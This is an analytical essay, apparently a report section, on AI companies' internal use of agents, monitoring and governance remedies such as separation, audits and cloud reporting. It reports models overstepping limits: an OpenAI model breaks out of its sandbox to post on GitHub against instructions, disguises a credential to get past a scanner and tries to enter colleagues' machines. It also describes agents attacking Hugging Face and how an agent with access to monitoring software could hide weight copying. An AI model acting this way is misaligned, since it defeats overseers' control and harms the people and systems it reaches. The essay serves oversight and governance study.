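The share of code written by Claude is a cruder measure. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That share is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much weaker at choosing goals. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at the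 company, The Decoder reports. Two-person approval is therefore becoming harder to maintain just as agents make it more useful.

Anthropic could not have people approve every action its agents take. It analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August, and reviewing a billion at 30 seconds each would occupy about 52,000 people full time for a month. Software does most of the checking. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that every action by these agents passes through a monitor before it takes effect, and that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

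These figures support the claim that a company can monitor its own agents very widely, but they don't establish how good the monitor is. Suppose that one decision in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor stops 99 per cent of those. In a month with a billion decisions, it would stop 9,900 harmful actions and let 100 through, and more than half of its 21,000 blocks would be false alarms. A monitor that stopped only half of the harmful actions could also block 21,000 actions in total. To tell the two monitors apart, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many each one caught.

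### OpenAI pauses a model its own staff were using

OpenAI has provided the strongest evidence that one company's access to several kinds of record can help it find and correct misbehaviour. In the first half of 2026, it gave some staff access to a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused access after the model did things that the company's tests had not revealed.

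In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions ask participants to submit results on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

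In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. The model described its actions both to the user and in its reasoning.

Each action in such a sequence may look acceptable alone, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the incidents into tests and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better.

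OpenAI needed nobody's consent to do any of this. It could also read the model's reasoning, which the operator of a rented data centre could not. These advantages came from owning the model and the software around it, and owning the chips did not appear to contribute.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI treated the ones that were missed as minor. But the test was not demanding, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing these failures, and the model does not always repeat its behaviour in a replay.

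The actions that the safeguards missed show why permissions still matter. In one replay, the model explored other machines assigned to its user and tried, without a good reason, to enter other employees' machines. It failed, presumably because it lacked access. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The monitor prevented neither action, and the limits on the model's access determined how much damage it could have done.

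OpenAI then restored limited access inside the company and kept monitoring. If the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews it and may let the model continue. This is a weaker check than two-person approval because the user making that decision also wants the task finished. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards when it published its account several weeks later, on 20 July. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face attack to agents in tests it had run without comparable monitoring.

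Outsiders can confirm from public records that the model's submission reached GitHub, which OpenAI does not own, but they can check little else in this account. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during a test by the company Prime Intellect. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for how the model's work got out and how well the new monitor performs, and OpenAI published neither a count of incidents nor a detection rate.

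OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. By then it was applying least privilege more strictly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active whether or not anyone needs them.

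### When the agent's job is AI research

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued that a developer may use its most capable system internally long before the public hears of it. If that system is used to build better AI, it needs access to the company's most sensitive resources, and any mistake or hidden aim could carry over into its successors. Apollo Research also warned that a small group inside a company could use such systems to gain great power without outsiders noticing.

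| Resource | Why a research agent might need it | What misuse could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | To run and test the model | Copy it to computers where the company cannot monitor or stop it |
| Training code and data | To improve the next model | Change how the next model behaves, even after the company stops the agent |
| Compute allocation | To start experiments | Run work that nobody approved, or take chips away from safety research |
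| Monitoring software | To repair or improve it | Hide any of the above |

An agent with access to the monitoring software could hide everything else it had done, which is why the security credentials that OpenAI's agents obtained in July mattered. An agent that could reassign chips could do less noticeable damage. Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety work in a sample week in July, and such an agent might reduce that share without any manager deciding to.

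Vertical integration can widen an agent's access. If a developer rents its computing power, its credentials would not normally let an agent alter the cloud provider's own records. An agent inside a company that owns its data centres might also be able to reach the equivalent records there.

A company can still divide permissions among its agents. An agent that tests a model can send it questions through a service that never releases the weights. An agent that writes training code can work without permission to start a large training run. The company can also require any change to the monitor to be approved by two people on a team whose systems the agents cannot modify. These restrictions would slow research, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to loosen them.

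In OpenAI's published examples, the long-running model was pursuing the task it had, and in the credential case it described its workaround openly. The examples do not show a model concealing lasting aims of its own, which the most alarming version of the argument assumes. Even so, a persistent agent might disable a monitor merely because the monitor kept interrupting its work. Careful permissions would reduce that danger, but they would do much less against a small group seeking power, because the people misusing the agents might also control the permissions.

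### What the companies' risk reports answer

Developers' public documents address some of these concerns. A system card is the safety document published with a model's release, so it is poorly suited to a model that the company keeps for itself. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover such models. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two models from Anthropic's August 2026 report. One was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and the other was somewhat more capable and meant only for internal use.

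The same edition disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, the combination that worries critics most. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement in September that it monitors 100 per cent of agents' actions, because that figure covers only its most-used internal platform, not the whole company.

METR has reviewed several of the companies' claims, with varying access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. In a separate review, METR (2026) found a miscounted survey response in the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to update the public version.

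*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the report's argument was coherent, but they could not check for themselves which permissions Anthropic's agents had. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

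METR had much more internal data for a review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with good access could therefore accept Anthropic's conclusion about the danger but dispute whether its models were still below the threshold.

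Other readers can check little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made this conclusion harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers speed up too, increasing the risks that worried METR.

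Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its employees. An evaluator with that access could look up an agent's permissions directly and test whether the monitor stops the agent from exceeding them.

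## Laws and proposals: separation, outside audit and duties on cloud providers

METR was able to review how Anthropic uses its own agents only because Anthropic gave it access. Lawmakers could give outsiders a legal right to inspect. They could also bar companies from owning adjacent layers of the stack, or require data centre operators to report on the developers who use their facilities. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 offer a rough test of these remedies.

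### Splitting the cloud from the layers above it

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue for structural separation, which would forbid a firm in one layer from owning a business in another. They see the strongest case for separating cloud computing from the layers above it. A cloud company would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity, and could not favour its own models because it would have none. Google would have to give up either its cloud or Gemini, and SpaceX either Colossus or Grok. The proposal leaves chips and data centres together for now, because joining them may have technical benefits. In a later essay, *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman calls more broadly for separations that would keep AI firms from integrating vertically.

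Their case is mainly about competition. A cloud company with its own model can charge a rival developer more, serve it last or copy its product. They also worry about single points of failure. One attack, storm or mistake at a cloud provider could stop dozens of AI applications, and a flawed medical model could misdiagnose patients wherever doctors relied on it. They want rules in place before such harms occur, because antitrust lawsuits come afterwards and proceed case by case. They also expect AI companies to become harder to regulate as the companies grow richer and more entrenched.

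The main precedent for a separation rule is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, so that a railway with coal mines could not favour its own coal. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in 1909, holding that owning shares in a coal company did not by itself bring the company's coal under the ban. A separation rule for AI with the same gap would not cover the shares that Amazon and Google own in Anthropic.

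The US Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 similarly keeps companies that own banks out of unrelated businesses in general, partly to stop a bank from denying credit to its affiliates' competitors. Narechania and Sitaraman borrow another idea from banking, that a government can regulate core infrastructure strictly and still let outsiders build new services on it.

Separation is comparatively easy to enforce because a regulator only has to establish whether a company is in the forbidden business. If the company may stay integrated but has to treat its competitors fairly, the regulator must examine its prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid of their supplier.

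### What a separate cloud would have prevented

| Incident | Likely effect of separating the cloud | Monitoring lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts and images on X | None, because one company could still own both Grok and X | Very little |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI already rented its data centres | None |
| Google Cloud outage of June 2025 | Small, because every region would still have shared one control plane | Very little |
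| Kiro and Cost Explorer | Uncertain; Amazon would have had to get its agent from another company, which might have kept its own logs | Some of Amazon's direct access to the agent's records |

Separating the cloud would therefore have prevented little, but it would also have reduced the companies' monitoring only slightly, because the records that helped most came from the model and the application.

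A split higher up the stack, between xAI and X, would have mattered more. If a different company had owned X in January 2026, it could have blocked Grok's account while xAI was still offering the image tool. But the two companies would have needed an agreement before they could match Grok's outputs with the accounts that requested them. Separating models from applications would make monitoring even harder. Anthropic, for example, used records from both layers to trace the 2025 spying campaign.

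I think separation has a serious problem as a safety measure, because the splits that would create a useful outsider would also break up useful records. A law could require the separated companies to share security records, but the regulator would then have to supervise the sharing, which would make the rule less simple.

### Equal access can remove a veto

Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules to separation. A cloud company would have to serve every customer, with limited exceptions, and publish uniform prices. The same duty could apply to chipmakers while chips are scarce, and to companies that sell access to models.

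Equal-access rules would protect a small developer from a hostile supplier. They would also make it harder for a supplier to refuse a developer whose project it considered dangerous, the power AI Impacts wanted separate suppliers to have. When OpenAI withdrew from Cursor, for example, a regulator would have had to decide whether OpenAI was acting on its stated distrust of SpaceX or trying to weaken a competitor. A safety exception would need a standard of proof, or suppliers could justify any refusal by citing safety.

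Licensing could supply part of that standard. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) suggests that applications could be required to register with the model or cloud provider they use, so that someone can trace dangerous behaviour to its source. That would give separate companies some of the traceability that a single owner has.

They also want systems to work together more easily. With a common interface, a programmer could send an application's requests to Google's model instead of OpenAI's without rewriting much code. That would have helped the companies that scrambled when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. A more ambitious proposal would require competitors to use federated learning, in which many companies train one shared model while each keeps its own data. This would keep one company from having the benefits of usage data to itself.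 But all the participants would then depend on the same model, so its errors would affect them all.

Another proposal is a public option, a cloud that the government provides alongside the private ones. It would add a supplier that does not need Anthropic's or OpenAI's business. But the government would then be both supplier and regulator, and the US government's 2026 quarrel with Anthropic suggests that a developer might hesitate to depend on it.

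### What integration gains and what it shuts out

Separation can also make products worse. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of when this happens. In it, a developer sells its AI model to a deployer, such as Cursor, which adapts it into a product. A rival developer enters in a second period. The more the deployer has worked with the first developer's model, the cheaper it is to adapt that model further, but some of that experience is useless with the rival's model.

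The deployer decides how much effort to put into adaptation. In the first period its choice is:

effort = (1 + openness) × (revenue per unit of use − licence fee) ÷ (2 × cost factor)

Openness stands for the information and tools the developer provides, which make adaptation cheaper. In one of the paper's numerical examples, revenue is 5, the high licence fee is 2.5, full openness is 1.5 and the cost factor is 1. An independent deployer that pays the high fee and gets full openness chooses an effort of 3.125. If the two companies merge, the fee disappears and effort doubles to 6.25. The merged company also has no reason to withhold information from its own product team.

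The loss comes in the second period, when the merged company is committed to its own AI model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Xu and colleagues prove that the effect of integration depends on how much the deployer learns from experience with one developer's model. Integration raises the two companies' joint profit, consumers' benefits and total welfare (which also counts the rival's profit) if that learning is strong enough, but can lower all three if it is weak.

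A merged company that may use a rival's AI model for some of its work does less harm than one that shuts the rival out completely. But it will sometimes choose its own model when customers would be better off with the rival's, because it ignores the losses to customers and to the rival. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish between having access to a rival's model and using it.

This model assumes no misuse and no failures, holds the quality of the underlying AI fixed, and treats the deployer as a single company with a simple choice. It gives a reason to expect that separation would sometimes reduce investment in products, but it is not evidence about accidents. It also doesn't count the loss of the rival that integration shuts out, which could have served as a backup or as a checker with somewhat different blind spots.

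A milder rule might let a company stay integrated but require it to keep its products open to competitors' models. SpaceX has done this voluntarily at Cursor, which still offers Claude. Such a rule would preserve the company's incentive to invest and leave customers an alternative, but it would not require anyone to use a competitor's model to check Grok.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Merger review lets a government prevent integration instead of undoing it later. The largest current test is Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which would combine the leading AI chip designer with a platform that has more than three million models and 18 million developers.

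In October 2026, Reuters reported that US Justice Department officials had asked whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Officials also asked about Nvidia's other acquisitions, its investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. They are examining its earlier purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. The department routinely questions companies when it reviews a merger, and the inquiry may lead to no action.

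Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports the objection that Nvidia could still make models on the platform run fastest on its own chips. Chip designers such as AMD and Broadcom would struggle to prove that a difference in speed was deliberate.

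A voluntary promise also depends on who runs the company. Huang's resignation in November immediately raised doubts about Nvidia's support for open models, though the company later reinstated him. Pragya (2026), in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, reported in mid-November that the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Regulators who want the platform to stay neutral could make neutrality a binding condition of approval.

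Earlier inquiries give little reason to expect quick action. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, counted inquiries into Nvidia in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China, and judged that they had largely stalled. Britain's competition authority had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and five other large technology companies, but had not formally acted. Braithwaite thinks a leftward shift in American politics could bring a serious attempt to break up the largest technology companies. He also reports that Nvidia held talks about buying Reflection, which develops open models and competes with Nvidia's biggest customers.

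The reported questions concern competition, but the attack of July 2026 also raises one about disclosure. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents, expelled them and told the public before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and has backed it financially. If Nvidia owned it, Hugging Face would presumably still defend its servers, but Nvidia would have a reason to prefer settling the matter privately with OpenAI to announcing it. Competition authorities do not need to consider this, because losing an independent company that reports such attacks does not raise prices.

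### Giving an outsider the right to look

An outside audit leaves ownership unchanged and tries to provide the independent observer that is missing when one company owns every layer. Xu and colleagues note that a regulator can examine a developer's records in confidence, whereas public disclosure also helps competitors. They do not establish that confidential inspection is better overall, but the distinction answers part of the objection Anthropic made when it redacted METR's evidence.

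The EU AI Act gives an outside body the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, which can be adapted for many tasks. If the documents are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. For these tests, it can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

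Integration makes the Commission's work easier in one respect. If one company developed a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both. A single office could therefore trace a fault from Grok's model to the Grok app without first settling which company was responsible.

These powers are weaker over models that a company keeps in-house. The act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so the Commission would probably have had trouble using its powers on that model even if they had begun a month earlier. It could more easily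 have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have a state agency run a public register of AI auditors and give people a way to report auditor misconduct. The bill does not itself require developers to hire an auditor. A developer would still choose the auditor and negotiate what the auditor could see, so an audit would cover internal systems only if the contract or another law included them. A register could make it harder for a company to hire an incompetent auditor with whom it has close ties, but it would not have placed an outside auditor at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff found the agents' message board and let the test continue.

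An outside evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have asked in May why the company was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Anthropic plans to give these evaluators employee-level access, which would include internal models, permissions and monitoring logs. That is much more than the METR and Redwood investigators could examine at OpenAI.

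But the developers invite the evaluators, and a voluntary pledge gives evaluators no legal right to stay. Evaluators can object to a test but may have no power to stop it. They may also soften their objections if they expect to need another invitation, as the METR and Redwood investigators acknowledged in their own case. Their access also creates a security risk, because attackers have more reason to steal an account that can read everything. Read-only permissions would limit the damage from a stolen account.

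On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The accord has no legal force, so a company that gave its auditor too little access, or kept its internal agents out of the audit, would risk embarrassment but no penalty under it.

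An auditor would be especially useful for finding faults that companies overlooked in their own systems. A simple list of channels and the safeguards active on each would have shown that Anthropic had left one channel without its biological-weapons classifiers. An audit would probably have helped less with the Google outage of June 2025. An auditor might have noticed that Google copied policy data to every region at once, but Google's engineers knew the system better and had not treated that practice as dangerous.

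### Making the data centre report

Another group of proposals would use the company that owns the chips as a source of information about its customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that cloud providers could secure the hardware, keep records of who used it, verify what developers told the government and, in some cases, cut off a developer that broke the rules. A provider would identify its large customers and report very large training runs. It would not have to read their data, because the number of chips and the length of a run reveal a good deal about the training.

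Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run then takes about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Biden administration wanted developers to report their models. If the developer declares a tenth of that, the cloud provider can tell from its records that the figure is too low.

The United States began to adopt parts of this approach. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when they trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Sitaraman and Narechania had made a similar suggestion in 2023, comparing it with banks' duty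 to know their customers.

The check works because two companies hold separate records and only one of them is training the model. When SpaceX trains Grok-5 in its own data centre, it is both customer and provider, so its report of the training run is not independent evidence, and it is unlikely to cut off its own access. SpaceX could still provide a second account of Anthropic's work in the same buildings, although it competes with Anthropic and profits from the lease.

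A regulator could look for the missing evidence in suppliers' records. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold to SpaceX, and an electricity supplier knows how much power it delivers to a site. Google designs its own chips, but the contract manufacturers know how many they have made. These records can show that a company has enough hardware for a very large training run, but they are much weaker evidence that the run took place, because the company may be using the same chips to answer customers' questions. To check this at an integrated company, a regulator would need meters that the company could not alter, or inspectors who could examine the data centre's logs.

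Reporting would not reduce an integrated company's monitoring, but it would have prevented none of the incidents. The provider would already have known that OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and chip use would not have revealed the attack. Identifying customers is more effective against a buyer using a false name. The spies who misused Claude did not need to rent a data centre, so the company selling access to the model would have needed a similar duty to identify customers.

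### How European finance treats concentration

Reports on training runs cover what a single developer is doing, whereas the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses how a technology supplier's failure would affect everyone else. DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It treats dependence on a few suppliers as a risk even if nobody has abused a dominant position.

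Before signing an important technology contract, a financial company must consider whether it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier or on others closely connected with it. It also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Each company keeps a register of its technology contracts, and supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers on which much of the industry depends. Cen and colleagues had to infer such dependencies from news reports, whereas European supervisors can require companies to disclose them.

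The supervisors then designate some suppliers as critical, based partly on how much disruption a large failure would cause and how easily customers could switch to another supplier. The first list, from November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect its premises and make recommendations. It can fine a supplier that withholds information, but it cannot simply order one to redesign its control plane. As a last resort, national authorities can require financial companies to suspend or end their use of the service.

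DORA would not have stopped Google from copying blank fields to every region in June 2025. At best, an overseer might have asked beforehand how widely one faulty change could spread, and a bank might have prepared another way to keep working. DORA mainly benefits customers, who learn which of their backups depend on the same supplier. The supplier loses no monitoring, because DORA does not limit how integrated it can be.

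A similar register for AI would need to include the model as well as the cloud, since customers who bought Claude through two clouds had no protection when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. It would also need to cover dependencies inside a company. DORA does not let regulators designate a supplier as critical if it serves only its own corporate group, which makes sense if the purpose is to supervise outside technology companies. For AI, the same exclusion would leave out a data centre that served only its owner's models, however many customers relied on them.
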